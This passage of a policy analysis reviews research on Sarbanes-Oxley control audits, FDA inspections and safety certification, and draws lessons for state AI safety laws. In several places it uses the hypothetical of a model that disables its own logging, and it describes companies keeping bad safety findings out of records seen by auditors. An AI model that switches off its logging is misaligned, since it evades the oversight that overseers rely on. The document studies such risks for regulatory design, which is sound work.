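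The companies that had warned investors fared no better on any of the four measures in the study, and usually fared worse. American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, a press release about the study, gives the differences:

| Consequence | How much more likely for companies that had warned |
|---|---|
| Shareholder class action | 5 to 10 percent |
| SEC enforcement action | About 6 percent |
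| New chief executive or chief financial officer within a year | 15 to 26 percent |
| Change of auditor | 6 to 9 percent |

Rice and colleagues describe the evidence on SEC sanctions as weaker than the rest. They controlled for the misstatement's size and duration and for the stock market's reaction to the restatement, so bigger errors at the companies that warned don't alone explain the pattern. The pattern also held among companies that showed signs of deliberate misreporting.

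Their explanation is that once management has told investors that its controls over sales, for example, are poor, it cannot easily claim surprise when the sales figures turn out to be wrong. The disclosure also helps the SEC pick cases it is likely to win. A manager who suspects a weakness therefore has a reason not to investigate too closely, since a written finding could later become evidence. The auditor also has a reason to hold back, because the client may resent an adverse opinion.

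This comparison covers only companies that later restated. A manager deciding whether to disclose a weakness doesn't yet know if a restatement will follow, and disclosure might prompt repairs that prevent one. Companies that gave warning may also have had worse management in ways the researchers couldn't measure, which would help explain why more of their executives left. Even so, the study found no sign that anyone punished companies more harshly for concealing a weakness. Without harsher punishment, the law has little force against a company willing to take the risk.

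SB 53's good-faith exception for false statements could create a similar incentive in AI. If an evaluator has written a memo showing that a model disables its logging, the company will find it harder to claim good faith. A cautious lawyer might then prefer that evaluators raise such findings in conversation, and employees would learn to keep bad news out of the records that an auditor or the Attorney General would read.

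### Warnings that proved right

Investors could still learn something from the weaknesses that companies did report. Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2015), in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, tested whether these weaknesses predicted fraud by top managers. Many accountants doubted that they would, because a chief executive who wants to falsify the accounts can order staff to bypass the controls. An earlier study had also linked weak controls to honest errors more than to deliberate manipulation.

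The researchers collected 14,093 auditor opinions on controls from late 2004 through 2007, of which 1,488 reported a material weakness. They used settled shareholder lawsuits and government enforcement actions to identify fraud that came to light in the three years after each opinion. They found 127 cases, and more than 90 percent of them named the chief executive, the chief financial officer or both.

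The researchers paired companies that had reported a weakness with companies that had not but were similar in size, losses, mergers and other traits that go with weak controls. Fraud later surfaced at 2.49 percent of the companies with a reported weakness, about 2.7 times the 0.92 percent rate among their matches. A reported weakness might also attract investigators, who would then find more fraud even if there were no more of it, but the link remained when the researchers dropped cases in which the lawsuit or enforcement action mentioned the disclosed weakness.

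Company-wide weaknesses, such as poorly trained accounting staff, weak internal audit or doubts about the competence or attitude of senior managers, accounted for the whole association with fraud. Problems confined to one account or process did not predict it. Of the 27 frauds found to be already under way when the auditor reported a weakness, only five involved the area the auditor had criticized. The paper's explanation is that general weaknesses give executives room to cheat wherever they like. If AI companies behave in the same way, an auditor who finds that executives routinely overrule the evaluators may have learned more than one who finds a flaw in a single test. Illinois's audits will cover a developer's governance, so they could find such company-wide problems.

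Even so, nearly 98 percent of the matched companies with a reported weakness had no fraud come to light within three years. According to GAO's account of the study, auditors had reported weaknesses before 36 of the 127 frauds but not before the other 91. The study does not address weaknesses that auditors missed or did not report. Together with Rice and Weber's results, it suggests that investors should pay attention to an adverse opinion but be only modestly reassured by a clean one.

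### Inspecting the auditors

By 2009 adverse opinions had become rare enough to worry regulators. An SEC official said that companies might have fixed their controls, or auditors might have stopped finding and reporting the flaws. The PCAOB suspected that auditors were applying a new, less demanding standard badly. From 2010 it told its inspectors to focus on whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on controls.

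DeFond and Lennox's figures show that adverse opinions from the Big Four fell, then partly recovered once inspectors became more critical. The PCAOB did not publish the number of audits it inspected at these firms before 2010.

| Year | Inspected audits with deficient work on controls | Adverse opinions, all clients | Adverse opinions, clients with misstated accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Not available | 10.0% | 19.9% |
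| 2007 | Not available | 6.3% | 13.8% |
| 2010 | 3.8% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| 2011 | 14.6% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| 2012 | 23.4% | 2.8% | 6.1% |
| 2013 | 32.7% | 3.6% | 9.0% |

The two trends might have coincided by chance, so the study examined 13,933 opinions from 2010 to 2013 and compared each audit firm's opinions over time, adjusting for changes that affected all firms in the same year. Firms issued more adverse opinions after inspectors had criticized their work on controls. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion rose from 2.0 percent after a mild inspection report to 5.2 percent after a severe one. Criticism of other parts of the audit had no such effect, which is consistent with auditors fixing the specific work that inspectors had criticized.

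Several results count against the possibility that auditors took the easier route of issuing adverse opinions just to look tough. Adverse opinions also increased among clients whose accounts were wrong, and the link between misstatements and adverse opinions did not weaken. Firms that had issued more adverse opinions did not receive more lenient inspections afterward. Audit fees rose at the firms that face yearly inspection, which suggests that these firms were doing more work.

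This is some of the best evidence so far that outside checking can improve a mandated report, but it has limits. Every firm that audits US public companies faces inspection, so the study had no uninspected firms for comparison. It also could not determine whether the gains justified the higher fees. Even in 2013, Big Four auditors gave clean opinions on controls to 91 percent of the clients whose accounts contained a material misstatement. Inspection had raised the detection rate from a very low level, but it was still low, at less than half the 2005 figure.

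The inspectors reviewed the auditors' files to check whether the tests could support the conclusion. In most of the deficient audits, the auditor had tested the controls inadequately. This kind of review matters for AI because Illinois's rules about who may audit an AI developer can't establish whether a particular audit was any good.

### Companies without an auditor's opinion

The exemptions let researchers ask whether the outside auditor's opinion on controls is worth having. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates the effects on exempt companies from 2007 to 2014. The companies saved $388 million in audit fees, but operating performance was $719 million lower at those that failed to report weaknesses and so did not fix them. The missing disclosures also delayed an estimated $935 million fall in market value. This sum is not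 a loss of the same kind, since the shares would have fallen anyway, but people who bought them during the delay paid too much.

Shareholders of every exempt company shared the savings, but the costs fell on shareholders of the minority that misreported. An exemption can therefore look sensible to most companies even if its total cost exceeds its benefit. The estimate depends on correctly identifying companies with unreported weaknesses, which is inherently difficult.

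*Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019, last revised 2024) is more favorable to exemption. In 2020 the SEC exempted most companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue from the audit. McCallen and colleagues compared changes at these companies with changes at companies just above the revenue limit, and found no evidence that material weaknesses, misstatements or unusual accounting adjustments had increased at the exempt companies. Few of the exempt companies chose to keep paying for the audit, which the researchers take as a sign that managers did not think it worth the money.

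Both results can be right, because the exemptions covered different companies. Ge and colleagues studied small companies in the years before the 2020 change. The 2020 exemption covered companies with larger market values but little revenue, such as biotechnology firms that spend years developing a drug. Such companies may have fewer sales to misrecord, and many had already built their controls while auditors were checking them. Those controls would take longer to decay than a company that never had them would take to get into trouble.

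Exemptions also make the evidence on material weaknesses hard to interpret, because they remove an auditor who would have found them. The number of reported weaknesses could hold steady while the number of real ones rises. The finding on misstatements is less affected, though someone still has to discover a misstatement before researchers can count it. Managers' reluctance to buy the audit is ambiguous too, because those with something to hide would also decline it. On balance, the evidence suggests that attestation helped at some small companies and that removing it from low-revenue companies has not done visible harm.

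GAO's report covers a random sample of 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023, and its results cannot be generalized to other companies. Among exempt companies, 41 of 56 cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of 44 companies that needed an auditor's opinion on their controls. Because every company in the sample had restated, the comparison cannot show whether exemption makes errors more common. SEC figures in the same report address that question more directly. From 2014 to 2016, about 2.5 percent of small exempt companies made a material restatement each year, compared with 2.7 percent of midsize companies that needed an auditor's opinion. Newly listed exempt companies had a higher rate, 4 percent, but they were also younger.

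GAO's cost figures come from another sample that cannot be generalized. Audit fees at 98 companies rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year they lost their exemption. Among 96 of these companies, those that needed attestation paid 19 percent more than exempt ones after GAO adjusted for revenue. These figures are approximate because auditors do not bill separately for attestation. Companies also pay for their own staff and software. In a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million on this internal work. A member of one company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounting, told GAO that its auditor spent 8,000 hours testing controls in 2024, up from 3,000 in 2012.

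### Controls built for the auditor

Much of that time goes into proving that controls exist and work. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, argued in testimony to a House subcommittee that companies had come to design controls so that auditors could check them, at the expense of controls that work (*Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, 2025). Michael Power's *The Audit Society* described the same tendency. Cunningham also described audit teams so busy documenting controls that they sometimes spent less time on difficult accounting judgments, a frequent cause of restatements. Questions from PCAOB inspectors about last year's controls could also interrupt work on this year's accounts.

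Cunningham relies on practitioners' accounts for the distraction itself, but the testimony has firmer evidence that the reports give little warning. According to the Center for Audit Quality, only 8 to 26 percent of the control reports that preceded a material restatement between 2013 and 2022 identified the relevant problem. Another 50 to 60 percent identified it only afterward. These numbers extend Rice and Weber's finding well beyond the early years of SOX. They are consistent with Cunningham's explanation, but weak penalties for failing to report problems would explain them equally well, and both could contribute.

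Cunningham also treats continuing restatements, 479 in 2024, as a sign that SOX has not materially reduced errors. That evidence is weaker, because a stricter audit can raise the number of restatements by uncovering errors that a lax one would miss. Outside events can also affect the number. GAO attributes a spike in 2021 mainly to a boom in shell companies that raise money on the stock market to buy another business.

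The testimony supported exempting more companies from attestation, and on May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed a much broader exemption than its earlier ones. In a comment letter opposing the proposal in its current form, law professor Georgiev (2026) noted that about 81 percent of the US companies in the SEC's analysis could forgo an auditor's opinion on their controls. Many of them already can. The proposal was still pending in September, when *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that accounting firms were trying to protect more than $400 million in fees. Both the auditors who defend the requirement and the companies that want to be rid of it have money at stake.

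## Sarbanes-Oxley: what changed in how companies operated

Even a control report that misses serious weaknesses can do some good if preparing it leads staff to fix faults they would otherwise have left alone. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 papers in accounting, finance and law on the act's effects, and concluded that companies' financial reporting seemed to have improved but that there was only weak evidence that SOX was the cause. The direct costs were substantial and fell disproportionately on smaller companies, though they declined over time. It was still unclear whether the benefits exceeded the costs.

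The act's costs are easier to count than its benefits. A company can add up its audit fees, but nobody can observe the frauds that better controls prevented or the ventures that cautious managers turned down. Coates and Srinivasan judged such effects at least ten times harder to estimate than the direct costs. In surveys, executives and investors did not regard the act as a significant problem once regulators had relaxed the audit rules in 2007, and their answers suggested that it might even have been worth its cost. But politicians kept attacking it, helped by clear figures for the costs and none for the benefits. The AI laws will probably meet the same difficulty, because a developer can count the hours its staff spend on filings but not the accidents that its risk program prevented.

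SOX required companies to disclose weaknesses in their controls but not to fix them, so a company could report the same weakness year after year. A 1977 law already obliged public companies to keep controls that give reasonable assurance about their accounts, and SOX did not change that standard. It relied on investors and the threat of lawsuits to push companies to improve. Coates and Srinivasan believe that this pressure led companies to change their control systems significantly. Other researchers have looked for effects beyond the control systems themselves, in warehouses and factories.

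### Records that managers also use

Better controls could improve daily work because managers make decisions using many of the same figures that accountants publish. A company that records its sales badly will also forecast them badly, then make too many goods or too few. If it understates what a product costs to make, it may sell the product at a loss.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Does Ineffective Internal Control over Financial Reporting affect a Firm's Operations?*, found that companies with a material weakness in their inventory controls sold and replaced their stock more slowly than companies with effective controls, and were more likely to write down its value. A summary of the study, Simplestudies' *Impact of material weaknesses in internal controls on operational performance*, gives the average turnover as 8.37 times a year for companies with the weakness and 14.03 for those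 without, or about 43 days of holding stock compared with 26. These averages can also reflect differences between industries, since a grocer replaces its stock faster than a jeweler. When companies fixed weaknesses in how they tracked inventory, their turnover, sales, gross profit and operating cash flow rose.

*Internal Control and Operational Efficiency* (Cheng, Goh and Kim, 2018) used a broader measure, covering 4,300 companies from 2004 to 2013. It scored each company from 0 to 1 on how much revenue it produced from seven inputs, including equipment, production costs, overheads and research spending, compared with the most efficient companies in its industry. The average score was 0.572 in years when a company reported a material weakness and 0.663 in other years.

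Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for size, age, cash flow, the previous year's efficiency and other traits. The remaining gap was 0.013, about 2 percent of the average score, which would move a company with a weakness down about two places in a ranking of 100 companies in its industry. That figure may be too low, because a weakness that had been doing damage for years would already have lowered the previous year's score, or it may be too high, if companies with weak controls had other faults that the data did not capture.

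The effect was larger when the weakness was in computer systems or was a shortage of trained accountants, either of which can corrupt many internal reports at once. This supports the idea that bad records lead to bad decisions. Even so, Cheng and colleagues cite a survey of 2,901 corporate insiders in which managers did not believe that Section 404 made their companies more efficient. An effect of two places in a hundred would be hard for managers to notice.

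### Weak controls or weak management

A company with poor controls may simply be badly run. A careless chief executive can neglect both the bookkeeping and the warehouse, so faulty controls and slow-moving stock would appear together without either causing the other. A lack of money or staff could have the same effect. Among 261 companies that disclosed weaknesses soon after SOX, Ge and McVay found that poor control usually went with too few resources for accounting controls. In *Is Operational Control Risk Informative of Undetected Financial Reporting Deficiencies?*, Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Vyas (2016) found signs that weak operational controls point to reporting problems that the official assessments missed, which also fits a common cause.

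Comparing a company with its own past deals with part of this objection. Cheng and colleagues studied the 915 companies that had reported at least one weakness. When a company reported none the following year, its efficiency rose almost two percentile points more over two years than that of the others. A company's industry, location and long-standing habits cannot explain that gain, because they were the same before and after the repair.

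Another change made at the same time as the repair could still explain the rise in efficiency. For example, a board might replace the chief executive, and the new one might hire better accountants and also close an unprofitable plant. Efficiency would then rise even if the accountants had contributed nothing. In an earlier version of the study, Kim and Goh found that efficiency was already low in the years before companies disclosed a weakness, and that the gap closed after the repair. Undisclosed weaknesses would produce this pattern, but so would bad managers who were later replaced.

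Some of the repairs also were not real. Andrew Imdieke, an accounting researcher at the University of Notre Dame, examined company filings from 2004 to 2018 and found cases in which a company declared a weakness fixed and the problem later resurfaced. According to the university's Mendoza College of Business, repairs that companies declared complete in under a year were significantly more likely to fail. Imdieke also noticed that auditors rarely seemed to challenge companies over missing disclosures, and that the SEC rarely pursued companies that did not disclose how they would fix a weakness. Counting false repairs as real in a before-and-after comparison would usually make real repairs look less useful than they are.

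Imdieke, Li and Zhou (2023), in *Does the Presence of an Internal Control Audit Affect Firm Operational Efficiency?*, also tested whether the outside audit helps, apart from the quality of the controls. They found that small companies whose controls were audited were more efficient overall than those with only a management report. Audited companies turned over their inventory faster and innovated more, but they were less efficient in overhead spending, perhaps partly because of audit fees. The researchers attribute the gains to problems that auditors caught and to ideas that auditors brought from efficient clients nearby.

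That study covered companies worth up to $150 million between 2007 and 2019 and compared each company with itself over time, according to Niccum (2022), in *Controversial internal control audits improve operational efficiency for small firms, study finds*. This design makes it difficult to separate the effect of the audit from the effect of growth. A company usually gains or loses the audit requirement when its market value crosses a legal limit, so a company that has just begun to need an audit is often growing, and growth could raise efficiency by itself.

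### Factory inspections before and after control audits

Inventory and efficiency depend heavily on financial records, so gains there reveal little about whether a reporting program helps or harms safety. The working paper *Operational Externalities of Intense Scrutiny over Financial Reporting Controls* (Down, Schroeder and Shepardson, 2022) studies an outcome that depends less on those records. It examines what the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found when it inspected companies that make food, drugs, medical devices and similar products.

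Keeping correct accounts and keeping a production line clean are separate tasks, but both take money, managers' attention and internal auditors' time. The first control audits were demanding enough to raise audit fees by 97 percent, according to earlier research the paper cites. If companies diverted these resources from their factories to the audits, FDA inspectors should have found more problems.

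The inspectors mostly examine procedures, such as whether staff at a device maker follow their work instructions or whether a food company tests the computers that monitor its processing line. When they find a deficiency, they issue a notice called Form 483, and management has 15 days to explain how it will fix the problem. Down and colleagues recorded whether each company received a Form 483 during the year.

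The FDA might have become stricter or more lenient for reasons unrelated to SOX, so the study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at affected companies with the change at unaffected ones. From November 2004, companies with more than $75 million of shares in public hands needed an auditor's opinion on their controls, while smaller companies did not. The share of companies that received a notice fell from 26 to 21 percent among the larger companies and rose from 7 to 9 percent among the smaller ones. If the larger companies would otherwise have followed the same trend as the smaller ones, the audits reduced their rate by 7 percentage points, which is the 5-point fall plus the 2-point rise they avoided.

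Adjusting for traits such as size, age and profitability gives a reduction of 8 points. When the researchers limited the audited group to companies worth less than $150 million, which are more like the unaudited ones, the estimated reduction grew to 17 points. Both estimates are barely statistically significant. The paper describes them as about 30 and 65 percent of the rate before the audits, but the 65 percent is misleading because it divides the small companies' reduction by the rate for all larger companies. Small companies have fewer factories to inspect, so they probably started well below 26 percent. If they started near 15 percent, a 17-point reduction would leave almost no deficiencies, which is hard to believe.

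In the yearly figures, the two groups were already converging before the new rule took effect. This raises a more serious doubt, because a difference-in-differences estimate is reliable only if the groups would have moved in parallel without the rule.

| Share of companies receiving an FDA notice | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger companies, audited from November 2004 | 30% | 29% | 24% | 23% | 25% | 19% | 21% |
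| Smaller companies, not audited | 6% | 6% | 7% | 8% | 9% | 11% | 5% |
| Gap in percentage points | 24 | 23 | 17 | 15 | 16 | 8 | 16 |

The gap shrank by 7 points between 2001 and 2003, before any auditor had given an opinion under the new rule. In 2007, after three years of audits, it was only one point smaller than in 2003. Much of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the high rates of 2001 and 2002 and from one unusual year, 2006. SOX may have caused some of the early decline, because companies knew the audits were coming and may have started improving their controls in advance. The figures don't show whether this happened or whether the gap would have shrunk anyway.

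The study's other checks are more reassuring. The study counts a company that the FDA did not inspect as having no deficiency, so a drop in inspections could look like an improvement in factories. But when the researchers kept only the years with an inspection, the estimated reduction was larger, at 39 points, though this check used just 288 observations. The result also held when they gave more weight to the most comparable companies.

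Together, the figures are weak evidence that control audits made factories better and somewhat stronger evidence that they did not make factories generally worse. If the audits had drawn a lot of effort away from the factories, the audited companies' deficiency rate should have risen relative to the others, but it fell or stayed level. However, the deficiency rate measures factories' procedures rather than the quality of their drugs. If the procedures the FDA checks do little to prevent the faults that matter, it could issue fewer notices while the same number of patients received faulty drugs.

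### Companies without resources to spare

Companies at high risk of bankruptcy may have fared worse, which the average doesn't show. In the small-company analysis, the chance of an FDA deficiency fell by an estimated 20 points among companies not in financial distress. For the tenth of companies with the highest bankruptcy risk, the estimate is 29 points less favorable, which means a rise of about 9 points. The difference between the groups is statistically significant, but the paper doesn't test whether the 9-point rise itself could be due to chance. The estimated benefit also disappeared at companies that had lost money in each of the previous three years.

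Down and colleagues conclude that companies short of resources concentrated on financial controls at the expense of FDA compliance. A struggling drug maker, for example, might have only one experienced quality manager. If the finance department borrows them for two months to document how the company counts its stock, there may be nobody left to find out why a batch of pills failed a purity test. A richer company would hire someone else to do the documentation.

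Older companies and those with more cash benefited more. By the paper's estimates, the audits made no difference at a company about ten years old and did harm at younger ones. But the same formula predicts a rise of about 50 points for a two-year-old company, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Splitting 1,153 observations into small groups makes extreme estimates likely.

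The benefit was also much greater at medical device makers. Device rules require management reviews and quality audits, which resemble financial controls. A company that learned to do one well could apply the lesson to the other, whereas auditing experience is less useful for keeping a food plant clean.

Reporting without an audit seems to have changed little. From December 2007, the smaller companies had to publish management's own assessment of their controls, with no auditor's opinion. Their chance of an FDA deficiency then fell by about 2 percentage points, which could easily be random variation. Relative to audited companies of similar size, it fell by 10 points, but regulators had just relaxed the audit rules for those companies, so some of the difference may come from their factories getting worse as auditors became less demanding.

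### Changing the business to improve the accounts

Tighter rules on accounts also gave managers a reason to influence the figures in ways an auditor would not object to. A manager who wants to meet a profit target can change an accounting estimate, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills. The manager can instead change the business, by postponing a research project, offering discounts that pull next quarter's sales into this one, or producing more than demand justifies to spread fixed costs over more units. Accountants call the second approach real earnings management. The resulting accounts can be accurate, because the company really did postpone the research.

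Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that companies shifted from manipulating earnings through accounting estimates to manipulating them through business decisions. Manipulation through accounting estimates increased from 1987 until SOX passed in 2002, then fell significantly. Manipulation through business decisions had been declining before the act and rose significantly after it. Companies that only just met an important profit target showed the same shift.

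The study had no comparison group of companies exempt from SOX, so it could not separate the act's effects from those of the scandals that prompted it, which also made investors and auditors warier of accounting estimates. The researchers also inferred manipulation from unusual levels of production costs, cash flow and discretionary spending, which can have innocent causes. Still, the timing fits a plausible response to closer scrutiny. That response would complicate the finding that reporting quality improved, because investors may have received more honest accounts of companies that managers were running less well.

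An AI developer could respond similarly. When a launch date is close, managers cannot easily skip the tests their published framework requires, but they can take staff off an exploratory project that nobody outside the company knows about.

### Scarce specialists at AI developers

A legal risk program could crowd out safety work at frontier developers even though they have far more money than the distressed manufacturers. They can hire lawyers to track deadlines and writers to prepare filings, and AI models can draft much of the text. But few people can judge whether a test would reveal that a model disables its own logging on day-long tasks, and a developer cannot quickly hire many more of them.

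Mandated AI risk programs could run short of qualified staff. More than two decades after SOX, even companies that could afford to pay did not always have the accounting staff their controls required, although accounting has established degrees, examinations and far more practitioners than AI safety. According to the audit firm KPMG (2026), a shortage of accounting staff or expertise was among the main themes in the weaknesses that companies reported in 2025, and Imdieke observed that more large companies were reporting such shortages.

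If a developer has 20 alignment specialists and each spends one day a week answering questions from regulators, auditors and the legal department, it loses the equivalent of four researchers, however much money it has. In this respect it resembles the drug maker with one quality manager. Outside audits could add to the shortage, because the auditors Illinois requires must know frontier model safety, and some will come from the same small group of specialists. The effect should weaken as more people train for the work, but that takes years.

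The amount of specialist time a program takes also depends on what it requires. The result for device makers suggests that duties close to the existing work are more likely to help it. If a law requires a developer to retest a model after retraining and record what changed, the evaluators get information they can use in the next round of training, whereas a fourth version of the same summary for another jurisdiction gives them nothing new. Unaudited reports had a weak effect, which is a reason to expect less from California's current law than from the Illinois audits, although financial auditors have much better-established tests than AI auditors will.

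The heaviest duties in the state AI laws also depend on company size, starting at $500 million in annual revenue. A researcher could therefore apply the FDA study's design to AI developers by comparing how alignment staff spend their time at companies above and below that threshold, before and after the duties begin. With so few companies on either side, one change of leadership or one large hiring round could outweigh any effect of the duties. The staff time records would still be informative, but none of the four laws requires developers to publish them.

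## Statistical studies of other safety and compliance programs

SOX covers financial accounts, so researchers can only infer its effects on safety from indirect evidence, such as FDA inspections of factories. Other programs aim directly at injuries, pollution or contaminated food, and researchers have measured whether those harms fell. Most of these programs resemble the AI laws in that each company studies its own risks and writes its own plan for reducing them.

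### Rules that require a plan

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify rules by the stage of a company's work that they target. A regulator can prescribe equipment or methods, such as a particular chimney filter, or limit results, such as the amount of a chemical that leaves the chimney. Under management-based regulation, it instead requires the company to look for hazards, choose its own controls, monitor them and correct faults. To address a model that switches off its logging, a regulator could prescribe how to train the model, cap how often it may switch off logging, or, under management-based regulation, require the developer to look for such behavior and plan a response.

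Limits on results work well when a regulator can measure the results cheaply, and prescribed methods do when companies operate alike and their technology changes slowly. Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for management-based regulation where neither condition holds, because companies then know much more about their risks than the regulator does. In food processing, one of their examples, inspectors cannot see bacteria, and a company may have to ship perishable meat before laboratory results arrive. Processors also differ so much that a single set of methods would suit few of them.

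Frontier AI fits this description, though not perfectly. Nobody can measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe, and training methods change quickly. But there are only a few frontier developers, so more supervision is possible. The FDA does not approve fish processors' safety plans in advance, while Canada's better-funded regulator does. An office overseeing a handful of AI developers could read all their safety frameworks before they took effect, if it could hire people able to judge them.

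Companies also need a reason to look for hazards. Coglianese and Lazer give an example in which planning has a 10 percent chance of uncovering a change that saves the company $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the company will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10 percent chance that planning uncovers a change that helps only the public, and that the regulator would force the company to make at a cost of $2 million. The expected value of planning becomes

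0.1 × $1,000,000 − 0.1 × $2,000,000 = −$100,000,

and the company would rather not look. To change its mind, the expected penalty for not planning would have to exceed $100,000 plus the cost of the planning itself.

An AI developer faces the same choice when it decides how hard to search for dangerous behavior, since a bad finding could delay a valuable launch. Coglianese and Lazer think companies in most industries have too little reason to plan properly or to carry out expensive plans. The regulator must then be able to judge both the plan and how well the company carries it out. If it can check only whether a company follows its plan, the company will write one that is cheap to follow. California's law has this weakness, since it holds developers mainly to frameworks they wrote themselves.

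### The case for using it on AI

*Leashes, not guardrails*, a 2025 article by Coglianese and Crum, recommends management-based regulation for AI. They argue that fixed rules, or "guardrails", suit a technology used in predictable ways, but that AI has too many uses and changes too fast. For example, a ban on racial data would not stop a model from discriminating by zip code. They would instead require each company to identify possible failures, test for them, monitor the system in use and revise its plan, an approach they call a "leash". They add that an outside reviewer could help. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian at night in Arizona, and they suggest that a reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing in the dark.

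Coglianese and Crum concede that good results are "never guaranteed". Without continuing oversight, companies may let their compliance slip or write plans only to meet the requirement. Regulators or other outsiders will therefore have to audit the companies, and they will need information about how each company trained and operates its models. Coglianese and Crum also accept fixed rules for well-understood dangers, such as requiring a chatbot to mention a crisis line when a user asks about self-harm.

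Their argument against detailed rules is convincing for frontier models, but it also shows the main difficulty with the alternative, which is that a regulator who knows too little to write a good test may also know too little to recognize a bad one. Coglianese and Lazer similarly warned in 2003 that the conditions that rule out other kinds of regulation also make it harder to say what good management is. The outcome studies bear on whether companies plan well enough anyway.

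### Safety certificates and injuries

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from studies of OHSAS 18001, a voluntary international standard for managing workplace health and safety. A company sets up the required procedures and an outside body certifies them. The standard sets no limit on injuries, so a workplace could be certified and still be dangerous.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data for US workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by an estimated 20 percent, and those that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by an estimated 24 percent.

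Mixing up these two findings would make the program look more effective than it is. For example, ordinary factories might have 10 injuries a year, while those that apply for a certificate have 8 beforehand and 6.4 afterward. A buyer comparing certified factories with ordinary ones would see 36 percent fewer injuries, but certification would have reduced them by only 20 percent. Viswanathan and colleagues avoided this error by matching certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and comparing how injuries changed at each. As with repairs to financial controls, though, another change at the same time, such as a new manager, could explain part of the improvement.

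Safer workplaces are more likely to volunteer, which also makes it harder to predict what a mandate would do. A law covers companies that would never have applied. Their managers may put less effort into the program, but these companies may have more easy improvements left to make.

*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) also found that safety improved after certification, at 211 listed US manufacturers. The gains were larger where operations were complex and tightly coupled, so that a fault in one step quickly affected others. This is mildly encouraging for AI development, which is certainly complex, though the factories had accidents often enough to learn from them and AI developers may not.

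*A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2015) had less favorable results. It followed three certified and three uncertified Iranian companies, which recorded 998 injuries from 1999 to 2009. Injury rates hardly changed at two of the certified companies. At the third, the average rate fell from 15.9 injuries per 100 workers to 4.9, but it had been falling for two years before the year of certification, so certification may not explain the whole drop.

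Ghahramani and Summala concluded that certification does not guarantee better safety, but their study is too small to contradict the American estimate. The two companies that did not improve averaged about nine and seven injuries a year, so a 20 percent reduction would have prevented fewer than two injuries a year at each, which ordinary variation could easily hide. Ghahramani and Summala also suggest that companies may have deliberately left some injuries out of their records, especially after certification. If so, an apparent improvement could be partly a change in reporting.

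### Do audit ratings track serious injuries?

Auditors from South Africa's National Occupational Safety Association (NOSA) scored about 300 parts of a company's safety program and awarded up to five stars, rather than just a certificate. To receive five stars, a company needed a score of at least 91 percent and no more than about one lost-time injury per 100 workers a year. The best five-star companies could compete for a higher award called NOSCAR.

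In *The relationship between the implementation of voluntary Five-Star occupational health and safety…* (2014), Danish safety researcher Frank Huess Hedlund studied whether companies with more stars under the Five-Star system had fewer serious injuries. He counted only deaths and permanent disabilities, such as the loss of a limb, because companies can more easily hide or reclassify minor injuries. He used 234 questionnaires from manufacturers, covering 1997 to 1999. The expected numbers below are how many of these injuries the companies would have had at the average rates for South African manufacturing.

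| Rating | Permanent disabilities | Expected | Deaths | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three stars | 26 | 47 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Four stars | 28 | 136 | 15 | 12.8 |
| Five stars | 45 | 176 | 9 | 13.5 |
| NOSCAR | 8 | 59.7 | 0 | 5.9 |
| All companies | 107 | 419 | 29 | 37.6 |

NOSA companies had about a quarter of the expected number of permanent disabilities, a difference far too large to be chance. The evidence that they had fewer deaths is much weaker. If these companies had been no safer than average, they would have had 29 or fewer deaths about 9 percent of the time. Some companies may not have counted road deaths, and Hedlund calculated that correcting for this could raise that probability to 16 percent.

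Hedlund calls the star rating a "sound although imperfect" predictor of injuries. Companies with four stars had a lower rate of permanent disability than those with five, but a higher death rate than those with three or fewer. Part of the relationship is built into the ratings, because auditors counted injuries when they awarded stars. A company with a death also could not compete for the NOSCAR award, so the zero in the table is little evidence that the audits predicted anything. The study had no proper control group, so safer companies may have been more likely to join.

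Some companies deceived the auditors. In one case a safety officer concealed the deaths of two contractors by letting the company's rating lapse until the deaths fell outside the period auditors examined. In the survey, 72 percent of respondents disagreed that they could hide a sensitive problem from an auditor. Those who thought they could tended to have worse attitudes to safety, yet their ratings were not significantly lower. Hedlund traces the problem to auditors who know less than the company, can impose few sanctions and depend on it for fees.

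Illinois bars auditors' fees from depending on the result, but this removes only part of this conflict because the developer still chooses the auditor. NOSA's auditors could at least compare the paperwork with injury records. An auditor who checks only procedures can miss even obvious dangers. In 2012, at least 262 workers died behind locked exits and barred windows when a textile factory in Karachi burned down. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received a prestigious certificate that covered health and safety.

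### Planning that the law requires

All of those programs were voluntary, but 14 US states passed laws in the 1990s that required factories to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. The Massachusetts law made large users trace the chemicals through their plants and look for ways to use less. A state-authorized planner had to certify each plan, but the company could keep it confidential and did not have to carry it out. Legislators expected some plans to reveal savings that companies would pursue on their own. In a survey cited by Coglianese and Lazer, about 80 percent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

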